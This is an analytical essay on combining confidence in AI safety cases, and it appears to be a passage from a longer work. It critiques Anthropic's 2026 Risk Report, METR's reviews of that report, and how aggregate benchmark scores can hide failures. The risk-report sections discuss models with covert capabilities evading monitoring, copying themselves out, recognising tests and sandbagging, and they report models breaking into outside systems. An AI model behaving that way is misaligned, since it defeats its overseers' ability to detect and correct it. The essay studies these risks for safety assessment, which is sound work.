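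This reply doesn't cover a developer who divides an existing claim into smaller ones. Dividing a claim shouldn't change the total doubt much, but it will unless the reviewer adjusts the estimates. If a reviewer gives every claim 97% out of habit, splitting one claim into three lowers the total confidence from 97% to 91%. Smaller claims are often easier to check, so they may deserve more confidence. An earlier version of Bloomfield and Rushby's method let reviewers raise the result by hand to reflect this, but Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments hard to compare.

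### Pollock's weakest-link principle

Some philosophers deny that confidence must fall as premises accumulate. In *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, Pollock (2001) defends a weakest-link principle for reasoning that new information could overturn. Under this principle, if there are no counterarguments, an argument's conclusion is as well justified as its weakest premise or reasoning step, no matter how many it has.

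Pollock's main argument is that people rely on long lists of uncertain premises all the time. A hundred independent premises that are each 99% probable have only a 37% chance of all being true. If justification worked like probability, nobody could justifiably draw a conclusion from all of them together. Yet an engineer building a bridge will readily use a hundred separate measurements to calculate the size of a girder.

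Lotteries seem to be a counterexample to this principle. Suppose a fair lottery has a million tickets and exactly one winner. The claim that any given ticket will lose is 99.9999% probable. If the principle applied without restriction, the conclusion that every ticket will lose would be just as well justified, although it is certainly false.

Pollock avoids this result by appealing to the known fact that some ticket will win. For any given ticket, this fact and the reasons for thinking that all the others will lose together give a reason to think it will win, which is as strong as the reason to think it will lose. The two reasons cancel out, so nobody is justified in believing that the ticket will lose.

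That answer helps much less with a safety case. A reviewer who accepts a hundred independent claims at 99% each doesn't know that any of them is false, so no contradiction cancels the reasons for believing them. Pollock's principle would give the conclusion the same strength as a single claim, even though there is a 63% chance that at least one of the hundred is false.

The bridge example is also weaker than it looks, because a girder can be strong enough even if some measurements are slightly wrong. Small errors partly cancel out, and engineers leave a safety margin, so the measurements are not links in a chain that breaks if any one of them fails. Pollock was asking when a person is justified in believing something, and he denied that the answer is a probability. Someone deciding whether to release a dangerous model also needs to know the probability of a mistake, because a mistake could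 do enormous harm.

### Counterexamples to confidence formulas

Researchers have proposed more elaborate ways to calculate confidence. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a NASA study, reviewed twelve of them and found examples in which nine gave implausible results. Graydon and Holloway had no suitable worked example to adapt for the other three, so they could not test those in the same way.

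In one group of counterexamples, many strong claims hide a weak or missing one. If 19 sub-claims have 99% confidence and one has 1%, their average is 94%, which could lead a reviewer to accept an argument with an obvious gap.

The average confidence across sub-claims depends on how the author divides the argument. Two sub-claims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%. If the author replaces the stronger one with ten smaller claims, each also at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. Giving the ten new claims the same total weight as the original would prevent this, but the result would then depend on the choice of weights.

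In a third example, a safety argument relied on a list of hazards. Under one technique, reducing confidence in the list's completeness from 99.9% to 0.01% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from about 90% to 86%. But an argument that deals with every hazard on a list gives very little support for the system's safety if the list is almost certainly incomplete.

Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence that any of the techniques worked. Most proposals relied on an example that gave a plausible answer. One team had run an experiment with 31 master's students, and another had surveyed 21 safety experts after giving them a presentation. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the techniques needed further validation before anyone recommended using them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom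 13 had negative views of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

### Assurance 2.0 and the use of numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby address this by checking a safety case's logic before calculating confidence in it. In Assurance 2.0, their method for building and reviewing safety cases, the developer must first show that the evidence supports the sub-claims and that the sub-claims establish the conclusion. Reviewers then search for defeaters, and the developer must refute each one, change the case or the system, or show that the remaining risk is negligible.

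This procedure blocks the most extreme counterexamples. A sub-claim with 1% confidence would fail the logical review before the calculation began, so its neighbors' high scores could not hide it. It is less clear whether a sub-claim with 60% confidence would pass, because Assurance 2.0 lets practitioners decide how much evidence is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby answer the counterexamples, but they support their own formulas with worked examples, not with the experiments or historical studies that Graydon and Holloway asked for.

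Bloomfield and Rushby originally recommended the product and sum-of-doubts methods but no longer do so for general use, because both give very low confidence in the top-level claim of any large case and largely ignore how the argument works. They now choose a formula based on why an argument has several sub-claims. For the seven-day response they still multiply the estimates, because each step depends on the success of the one before it and the estimates already account for this.

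They use a weighted average when sub-claims cover mutually exclusive cases. In their example, one hazard occurring alone accounts for 60% of the concern, another occurring alone for 30%, and everything else for 10%. Confidence of 90%, 95% and 80% in the three cases gives 90.5% overall.

Bloomfield and Rushby cite Challenger as a warning about unjustified precision. Engineers were seriously concerned about how the O-rings would perform in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty. Vague words can also mislead. The Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba failed in 1961 partly because officials had understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways.

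They therefore recommend using confidence figures to compare arguments, find weak parts and decide where more work is worthwhile. *Confidence Measures*, an earlier set of slides on Assurance 2.0, also rules out using probabilistic doubt for overall decisions. Barrett and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the seven-part example.

A confidence figure also can't show whether the person making the decision understands the argument behind it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that this problem is growing because AI can now produce coherent documents that nobody involved fully understands. They propose that decision-makers submit a short safety case about their own understanding and show that they can explain, challenge and revise the main argument. Decision-makers would also list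 what they don't understand and say whether it matters. The researchers have designed tests for this but have not yet tried them on anyone.

### Two lines of argument for one claim

A second argument for the same claim can raise confidence, whereas adding a claim that an existing argument depends on does not. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the claim that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning instructions that should never run. Testing gives 95% confidence, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. If the doubts are independent, they multiply to 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, and confidence rises to 99.5%.

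The two lines may not be independent. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that a reviewer is 90% confident that they are and multiply by that figure, which reduces the total to about 89.5%. This is lower than the 95% from testing alone, although adding static analysis can't have made the tests worse. If the only doubt is about independence, and testing deserves 95% confidence either way, the total should be at least 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%. Bloomfield and Rushby's treatment of overlapping arguments supports this correction, since it gives two lines whose doubts overlap completely the same confidence as the stronger line.

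A shared assumption can cancel most of the gain. Suppose there is a 4% chance that both the tests and the static analysis examined a different version of the program from the one the company will run. If total confidence is still 95% in testing and 90% in static analysis, the chance that both fail is about 4.1%, and combined confidence is about 96% instead of 99.5%. If the shared assumption accounted for all 5% of the doubt about testing, static analysis would add nothing. A common cause of failure among safeguards has the same effect.

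Shared assumptions can be hard to see because they are often made early. Programmers write a system from a specification, and testers use the same specification to decide which results are correct. If the specification is wrong, the system may do the wrong thing and still pass every test.

A reviewer's initial opinion can have a similar effect. Barrett and colleagues recommend judging evidence partly by how much it raises the probability of a claim, since the claim may have seemed likely from the start. Suppose the reviewer thought the claim about unreachable code was 50% likely before seeing any evidence. If the two lines of evidence are independent, [Bayes' theorem](https://en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Bayes%27_theorem) gives a combined confidence of 99.4%. If the reviewer already thought the claim was 90% likely, static analysis that leaves it at 90% adds nothing, and the combined confidence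 is only 95%.

Pollock denied that separate arguments for a belief add up. He thought the belief was only as justified as the stronger argument made it. He accepted that two people's reports can justify more confidence than one person's, but only because claims are more often true when both people make them. In a community where people back each other up mainly when they are lying, a second report would make the claim less likely to be true. Similarly, a developer with two arguments for safety needs evidence about how often both are wrong together.

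In their cyber example, Barrett and colleagues suggest detecting new attacks through online forums where criminals talk and security reports that companies share. If each source independently gave 60% confidence that the developer would detect an attack within a day, the two together would give 84%. With the other six figures unchanged, confidence in the seven-day claim would rise from 17% to 24%. The gain would be smaller if attackers who avoid one source also tended to avoid the other.

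For AI systems, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, look for a second line of argument outside the model. They think that trying to make the model trustworthy provides little credible assurance, because training can't remove a huge number of individually rare defects. They would treat the model as an untrusted component and have separate software check what it does. If the checker must also use AI, they want it to differ from the model and be demonstrably more reliable. Even a separate checker can inherit the model's mistakes if it relies on the model's account of events, as one of Anthropic's monitors would have done in the Mythos 5 incident.

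## A published risk assessment taken apart

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, assesses the catastrophic risks from the company's own models. Its 186 pages cover misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development (R&D), and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment section states its argument formally enough for a reader to tell which claims are links and which are layers. It follows a 2025 pilot report, which Sam Bowman of Anthropic called the company's first attempt at a misalignment safety case in his talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*.

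Anthropic's top conclusion in that section is that the risk was low as of July 15, 2026, up from "very low" in February. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also said the evidence could still plausibly support a rating of "very low".

The assessment covers the risk that a model with powerful access inside an organization will use that access to tamper with the organization's systems or decisions, making serious harm more likely later. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen, such as a model doing poor work on safety research, planting flaws that help a future misaligned model, copying itself to outside computers, or distorting decisions in a government. The assessment mainly concerns two models, Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily for tasks such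 as writing software and generating training data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

### The eight claims

In plain words, Anthropic claims that:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately get around the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain them.
2. The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is low.
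3. The models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is pervasive, meaning it affects their behavior across a wide range of situations, and that Anthropic has missed.
4. The expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in particular contexts, and that Anthropic has missed, is low.
5. Anthropic is likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment.
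6. Anthropic is somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment.
7. Anthropic's threat modeling, including its list of pathways, is sufficient.
8. The risk that someone deliberately builds misalignment into a model is low.

### Which claims must all hold

Anthropic's core argument treats the total expected harm as a sum:

Total = known misalignment + unknown pervasive misalignment + unknown context-dependent misalignment + pathways not on the list + deliberately engineered misalignment

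It then writes the harm from each kind of naturally arising misalignment as the product of, in effect, how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and what fraction of that harm Anthropic would fail to mitigate. The table below shows where the eight claims fit into this structure. The claim about covert capabilities underlies the whole table.

| Source of harm | Why it should be rare or mild | What should limit the harm if it isn't |
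|---|---|---|
| Known misalignment | Claim 2: low expected harm | Claim 5: mitigation likely |
| Unknown, pervasive | Claim 3: very unlikely to exist | Claim 6: mitigation somewhat likely |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Claim 4: low expected harm | Claim 5: mitigation likely |
| Pathways not on the list | Claim 7: threat modeling sufficient | No separate claim |
| Deliberately engineered | Claim 8: low risk | No separate claim |

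The rows are links, because the total is low only if every row is low. The claims within a row are layers, because the row stays low if either claim is strong enough. For example, if a model had pervasive misalignment, Anthropic might still catch it before the model did catastrophic harm.

Adding up the rows gives nearly the same answer as a weakest-link rule when one row is much worse than the rest. Suppose four rows each carry a 0.1% risk and the fifth carries 2%. The total is about 2.4%. Halving all four smaller risks lowers the total only to 2.2%, while halving the largest lowers it to 1.4%.

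In one of the rows with a single claim, Anthropic argues that its threat modeling is sufficient mainly by explaining how carefully it looked for pathways and by assessing each one it found. This resembles the argument in Graydon and Holloway's counterexample, where dealing with every hazard on a list showed little unless the list was complete. An unlisted pathway wouldn't necessarily lead to disaster, since general monitoring might catch behavior that nobody had predicted, but Anthropic doesn't separately claim that monitoring would do so.

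For deliberate sabotage, Anthropic argues that a useful backdoor would be hard to insert undetected and that few people would have a motive to try. The argument about motive doesn't depend on Anthropic's oversight, so a monitoring failure may weaken this row less than the others.

### The claim underneath the table

The claim about covert capabilities supports Anthropic's reading of the evidence for most of the other claims, rather than describing any one source of harm. Anthropic has not seen signs of severe hidden misalignment and treats this as evidence that there is none. That inference works only if a misaligned model would have shown detectable signs.

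A model with strong covert capabilities could defeat both layers, which makes covert capability a common cause of failure in the sense used for safeguards. Such a model could behave well during the alignment assessment, which would make the evidence for the third and fourth claims misleading, and it could also avoid the monitoring that the fifth and sixth claims rely on.

Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose that, if the models lack strong covert capabilities, there is a 2% chance that they have unknown pervasive misalignment and a 40% chance that Anthropic would fail to mitigate it. Together these give 0.8%. If the models do have such capabilities, the figures might be 30% and 90%, which give 27%. A reviewer who thinks there is a 10% chance that the models have them should then put the risk in this row at

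0.9 × 0.8% + 0.1 × 27% ≈ 3.4%

Nearly four-fifths of that comes from the possibility that the claim about covert capabilities is wrong. Multiplying the two layers' failure rates as if they were independent would hide this.

Anthropic lists four limitations of its argument. The leading one is that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Capabilities and tendencies might also change suddenly as models grow, and models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic thinks. These three limitations could weaken several rows of the table at once. The fourth, which affects only one row, is that context-dependent misalignment may take forms that are harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

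The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued first from prior expectations, such as experience with earlier models and the incentives that training creates, and then from the alignment assessment. Anthropic has since reordered the claims to begin with what the models can't do covertly, which makes the dependence easier to see.

### Combining "unlikely" with "somewhat unlikely"

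The core argument shows which quantities to add and which to multiply, but most of those quantities are described in words instead of numbers. The claim that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" rests on four sub-claims, each given a weaker rating than the claim itself.

| Evidence | Grade for unknown pervasive misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
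| Experiments that deliberately trained misaligned models | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training that produced these models | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment | Unlikely |

Four weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose two arguments find an outcome "unlikely", meaning a 20% chance, and two find it "somewhat unlikely", meaning 35%. If a reader would have put the chance at 50% before seeing any of them, Bayes' theorem gives about 1.8%, which most people would call very unlikely. If the reader would have started at 35%, the two "somewhat unlikely" findings add nothing, and the result is about 10%. If all four arguments depend entirely on one shared assumption, the combined figure may be no lower than 20%.

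The sub-claims, as worded, give no rule for combining these four grades into "very unlikely," and the arguments share an assumption. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment are both reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed severe misalignment. Anthropic had also argued from deliberately misaligned models that accidental training was unlikely to produce misalignment on that scale, and that the resulting behavior would be easy to notice. It became less confident in this evidence after OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's systems.

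Anthropic also doesn't grade how much damage unknown pervasive misalignment would do if it existed. If a cautious reader assumes the worst, the whole row depends on the misalignment being very unlikely and on a mitigation claim that Anthropic grades only as "somewhat likely."

Some of the claims about mitigation combine in the opposite way, because they form chains in which every step has to succeed. For reversible harms from internal use, Anthropic argues that a model would probably make many harmful attempts, that many of these would happen where they could be monitored, that Anthropic would probably detect at least one, and that it would then probably stop the problem. If "likely" means an 80% chance at each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded, the whole chain has a 41% chance of succeeding.

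Repeated attempts help the defender here, as they helped the attacker in earlier examples. A monitor that catches 20% of harmful actions has an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten, if its misses are independent. If the monitor can't recognize a particular kind of harmful action at all, repeating that action doesn't make detection more likely. The argument also fails when a model needs only one attempt, so Anthropic argues separately about irreversible harms, such as a model copying itself out of the company.

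Monitoring appears in both rows that rely on the fifth claim, so overestimating its quality would weaken both. Safeguards can have gaps that nobody notices for a long time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a classifier gap that had lasted eleven months in its assessment of chemical and biological risks.

Verbal grades avoid suggesting precision the evidence lacks, but they also make a claim hard to prove wrong. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that plans for outsiders to verify and audit AI companies are getting ahead of the science, because companies don't yet make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Anthropic's eight claims are structured, but most lack a stated observation that would move a grade from "low" to something worse.

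### METR's review of the misalignment section

METR, the research organization that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, reviewed the misalignment section in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

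This amounts to accepting the table's total while giving little credit to most of its cells. Anthropic presents two layers of protection for the known kinds of misalignment and two for the unknown kinds. If the evidence for good alignment is inadequate and the safeguards are weaker than they look, most of the protection comes from what the models can't do. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led Jurkovic and colleagues to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

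They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. That is a more basic problem than a gap in any one argument, because a method that nearly always returns "low" provides little information when it does. Suppose a method returns "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. A reader who started with a 20% chance of high risk should lower it only to about 16% after seeing a "low" result.

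Anthropic also included a review by Claude in the report itself. A model can notice inconsistencies in a long document, but if Claude shares blind spots or tendencies with the models under assessment, its approval is weak evidence about them. METR's reviewers don't have that problem, although they relied on Anthropic's report for their facts.

In their review, Jurkovic and colleagues found the evidence too weak to be confident about whether Anthropic's models are misaligned or whether its safeguards would fail, so the decision depends on an inability argument.

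### When the capability claim expires

The alignment and monitoring claims could in principle carry over to a stronger model with some retesting, but an inability argument no longer holds once a model gains the capability it was assumed to lack.

In the invented example above, the risk from unknown pervasive misalignment was about 3.4% when the reviewer thought there was a 10% chance of strong covert capabilities. The risk rises to about 14% if the next model has a 50% chance of having them, and to 27% if it certainly has them, even if the model's training and the company's safeguards get no worse.

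A post on Redwood Research's blog made a related argument about the alignment assessment of Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic introduced in April. It said such assessments weren't yet critical because models at that level seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. That reassurance is temporary too. The argument also gives a developer a reason to find out whether its assessments work while mistakes are still unlikely to be catastrophic.

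Anthropic's own risk ratings have risen, as expected. In its risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the overall risk very low but higher than for previous models, and wrote that it would need to speed up work on mitigations to keep risks low. By August the rating had risen to "low." Three grades in six months are too few to establish a trend, especially since the August change partly reflected incidents and not just stronger models.

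Once the capability claim fails, Anthropic can keep the same conclusion only if the other claims are enough to support it, and in July METR didn't think they were. The company could produce better evidence of alignment, stronger monitoring, or both. It could also restrict what the model can reach, which limits the harm even if nobody knows the model's intentions. The time available depends on how quickly models are improving, which another section of the same report covers.

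### The review of automated R&D

Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. SiliconANGLE describes the threshold as twice the rate of progress before AI began to accelerate the work. In August, Anthropic said it had not reached this point but was less confident of that than before. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to show further improvement.

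METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models as of July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold by then. These findings are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning before the risk becomes high.

The disagreement is partly about how to report a figure close to a cutoff. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but put it below a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of the leading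 indicators in the private version implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

Nobody can measure the pace of research well enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In a wider assessment of Anthropic as of October, METR estimated that the company's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across other reasonable analyses of the data. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

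This finding also affects the misalignment section, whose conclusion depends on a capability limit. If capabilities grow twice as fast, a limit that would have held for a year holds for about six months. Adding the separate risks together wouldn't reveal this connection.

METR had reached a similar split verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February claim that the risk from automated R&D was very low (METR, 2026). It agreed with the claim but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few participants and vague questions, and had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR would probably have disagreed with the claim if it had used only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It also warned that the argument overlooked the possibility of a large speedup in research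 well before AI could do all of it. By the autumn, the two sides were trying to measure that speedup.

### What the reviewers could see and publish

The two later reviews had different terms, which affects how much a reader can infer from them.

| | October: misalignment | November: automated R&D |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal version of the report only | A private version of the report and extensive other non-public data |
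| Anthropic's rights | To veto publication and redact any part | To redact any non-public information |
| Redactions | None | METR describes all those that mattered to its conclusions |

Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight. They made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but didn't change any conclusions. Anthropic's right to veto a review can still affect which reviews the public sees, since nobody outside would know about one it had blocked. But Anthropic let this critical review through with its conclusions intact, which is some evidence that it wasn't using the right to suppress criticism.

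For the November work, METR's staff had access to internal data and researchers from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny, they held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the wider study that accompanied the review, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

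Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa quotes him as writing that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much." McCandlish conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to verify, but defended them because the missing details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up. The concern about competitors is reasonable if faster progress is itself a risk, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment. Readers can check the structure of Anthropic's argument, as in the table above, but not some of its most important evidence.

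*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since widened access. From October 15, it gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, and it has no veto over the risk analysis they publish. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request an outside review of the risk report, but Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the Trust had not done so for the August edition.

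Preparing for outside review had already helped Anthropic correct a mistake. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR in August came across some that the company's first search had missed. They scanned these and found the fourth break-in.

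## Evaluation suites and what an overall score hides

Most people who compare AI models see a grade or a leaderboard rank, and few will read a 186-page risk assessment. The grade or rank comes from an evaluation suite, which is a set of tests run in the same way on many models or companies. The suite combines the results of individual test items into a score for each dimension, then combines those scores into an overall score, and either step can hide a serious failure.

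### From test items to a leaderboard

*DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on nine dimensions, including sandbagging, deception and manipulation. Each score is the percentage of cases in which the model behaved safely, and the overall score is the unweighted average of the nine. Kimi-K2-Thinking had the highest overall score, 74.93, but its manipulation score was 1.11, tied for the lowest of any model.

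Every manipulation score in the results is a multiple of 1/90, so the test probably had 90 items and Kimi-K2-Thinking probably behaved safely on just one. That near-total failure lowered the model's overall score by only about 11 points, because manipulation counts for a ninth of the average.

All 14 models scored lowest on manipulation, so ranking them by their minimum score would ignore the other eight tests. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, would lead with 33.33, and Kimi-K2-Thinking would tie for last. Zhang and colleagues rank the models by plain average without defending that choice, and they warn that strength on one benchmark doesn't guarantee strength on others.

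Weighting the dimensions equally also gives each item in a smaller test more weight. Judging again by the steps between scores, one of the nine tests had about 32 items and another about 300. One item moves the overall score by 0.35 points in the smaller test and 0.04 in the larger. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, in second and third place, were 0.5 points apart, so two items in the smaller test could have reversed their order.

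The more dimensions an overall score averages, the less a failure on any one of them lowers it. In *ForesightSafety Bench*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) divide AI safety into 94 dimensions. If all 94 were weighted equally, a complete failure on one would lower a perfect score by about one point out of 100. They found that nearly all the models they tested did well on basic content safety, but much worse on newer concerns such as risky autonomy. A suite with many tests of basic content safety would therefore give most models a high average.

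### Company grades in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of models. The July edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts review the evidence, and each gives letter grades for the domains they know best. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages the reviewers' grades for each domain. The overall grade is the average of the six domain scores.

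| Company | Overall grade | Lowest domain grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F |
| xAI | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Three companies fail when their domain scores are averaged, but six fail in their worst domain. Every company has its lowest score, or ties for it, in existential safety, which covers preparation for AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities.

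A domain's grade can also hide a failure on one of its indicators. One of the six indicators for risk assessment is whether a company runs human uplift trials. None of the nine companies had run one for the models in the index, and a reviewer called this "a big threat vector." Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still received a C+ for risk assessment.

The institute sets no fixed weights for indicators so that reviewers can emphasize what they consider most critical. A reviewer can let a terrible result on one indicator decide a domain grade. xAI, for example, got an F for current harms after criticism over reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors. The institute acknowledges that this discretion makes grading less consistent. It then averages the six domain grades equally, without giving a reason, and reviewers can't prevent a good grade for sharing information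 from offsetting a bad one for existential safety.

Letter grades also make differences look clearer than the scores justify. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is a C in the institute's table but a C+ in its text, because it falls just below 2.3, the value of a C+.

### Pooled violations in AILuminate

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests whether chatbots give harmful answers in 12 hazard categories, such as hate, suicide and indiscriminate weapons. The official test has 1,000 prompts per hazard (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*). A group of language models classifies each response by whether it violates the benchmark's rules. The score for a hazard is the percentage of responses that do. The overall score is the percentage across all 12,000 responses, which equals the average of the 12 hazard scores because the categories are the same size.

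MLCommons then compares each score with a reference rate from two small, openly available models that did well on the test. A system is rated Poor if its violation rate is more than three times the reference rate, and Very Good if it is less than half the reference rate. Excellent requires a violation rate of no more than 0.1%.

Under the cut-offs in MLCommons' *English (US) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)*, a system's overall grade can be much better than its worst hazard grade. A system is graded Poor on indiscriminate weapons if more than 73.2% of its responses to those prompts are violations. Suppose 75% of a system's responses to weapons prompts are violations, along with 1% of its responses to all other prompts. Its overall rate is then 7.2%. The reference rates for the 12 hazards imply that any overall rate below about 14% earns at least a Good, so this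 system would be Poor on weapons and Good or better overall.

Ghosh and colleagues want a single top-level grade so that people without technical knowledge can answer questions such as "Should I release this system?" They provide the hazard grades for readers who need to know a system's strengths and weaknesses. Helping nontechnical readers is a good reason to publish one grade, but it doesn't explain why that grade should be an average. A system's lowest hazard grade would be just as easy to read and often more useful for deciding whether to release it.

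MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, which reports results for French, states that its tests have only negative predictive power, meaning they can reveal weaknesses but can't show that a system is safe. Failures are therefore the most informative results, and pooling all results into an overall score dilutes them.

### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) faced a similar choice with its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income into one figure for each country. Until 2010, the index was the arithmetic mean of three scores between 0 and 1, so a country could offset a drop in its health score with an equal gain in its income score, however low its health score already was. In 2010, UNDP switched to the geometric mean to make a low score in one dimension harder to offset.

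| | Health | Education | Income | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country X | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Country Y | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Country X ranks higher under the old rule and country Y under the new one.

Economist Martin Ravallion's *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* criticized the change. Under a geometric mean, doubling any one score raises the total by the same proportion, and a very small real improvement can double a score near zero. Zimbabwe's income in the 2010 data was $176 per person, just above the $163 that counted as zero. Ravallion calculated that an extra 51 cents of income per person would raise Zimbabwe's index as much as an extra year of life expectancy. In the richest countries, the equivalent amount was almost $9,000.

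An arithmetic mean of the same scores would have put the figure for Zimbabwe at about $18, which is also very low but far higher than under the geometric mean. Under the new formula, a rise in income of about $3 per person would have offset a loss of five years of life expectancy in Zimbabwe's index. Researchers who had worked on the index replied that it measures capabilities rather than welfare, so these ratios aren't prices for human life. UNDP has kept the geometric mean.

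The same problem arises with AI tests. The geometric mean of Kimi-K2-Thinking's nine scores is about 51. If the model had behaved safely on one more of the 90 manipulation items, its geometric mean would have risen to about 56, but its arithmetic mean by only 0.1. A scoring rule meant to draw attention to a serious weakness can therefore raise the overall score disproportionately after a trivial or accidental improvement in that weakness.

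*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) rescales four safety measures of 12 models so that the best model on each measure gets 100 and the worst gets 0, then combines the four with a geometric mean. The worst model on any measure therefore gets an overall score of zero, even if it resists 98% of attacks and the best model resists 99%. The paper uses this score only to describe the models, not as a calibrated measure.

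### Why the lowest score is usually too low

Reporting the score on the worst dimension avoids these trade-offs, but that score tends to be lower than the model's true worst performance. Every test score includes some random error, and the lowest of several scores is likely to be one that the error reduced.

Suppose a model behaves safely 90% of the time on every dimension, and chance affects each test score independently. The table shows roughly what its lowest score would be on average.

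| Number of dimensions | 100 items each | 400 items each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 5 | 86.5% | 88.3% |
| 10 | 85.4% | 87.7% |
| 20 | 84.4% | 87.2% |
| 100 | 82.5% | 86.2% |

The bias in the minimum score grows with the number of dimensions, so a suite with 100 tests will make the same model look worse than a suite with ten. Quadrupling the number of items in each test halves the bias. The bias is largest when the model is about equally good on many dimensions. If the model is far worse on one dimension than on the rest, luck rarely changes which one scores lowest, and the minimum is nearly unbiased.

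Testing in two rounds is usually the most efficient remedy. An evaluator runs a modest test on every dimension, then a much larger one on the few that scored lowest. The second round should use new items, and its scores should replace the earlier ones, because the original items were part of the reason those dimensions scored lowest.

A developer shouldn't be allowed to retest only after a failure and keep the better result. If an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing a test by luck, one such retry raises its chance to 36%. The evaluator should decide how many rounds to run and how to combine their results before seeing any scores.

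### False alarms from many gates

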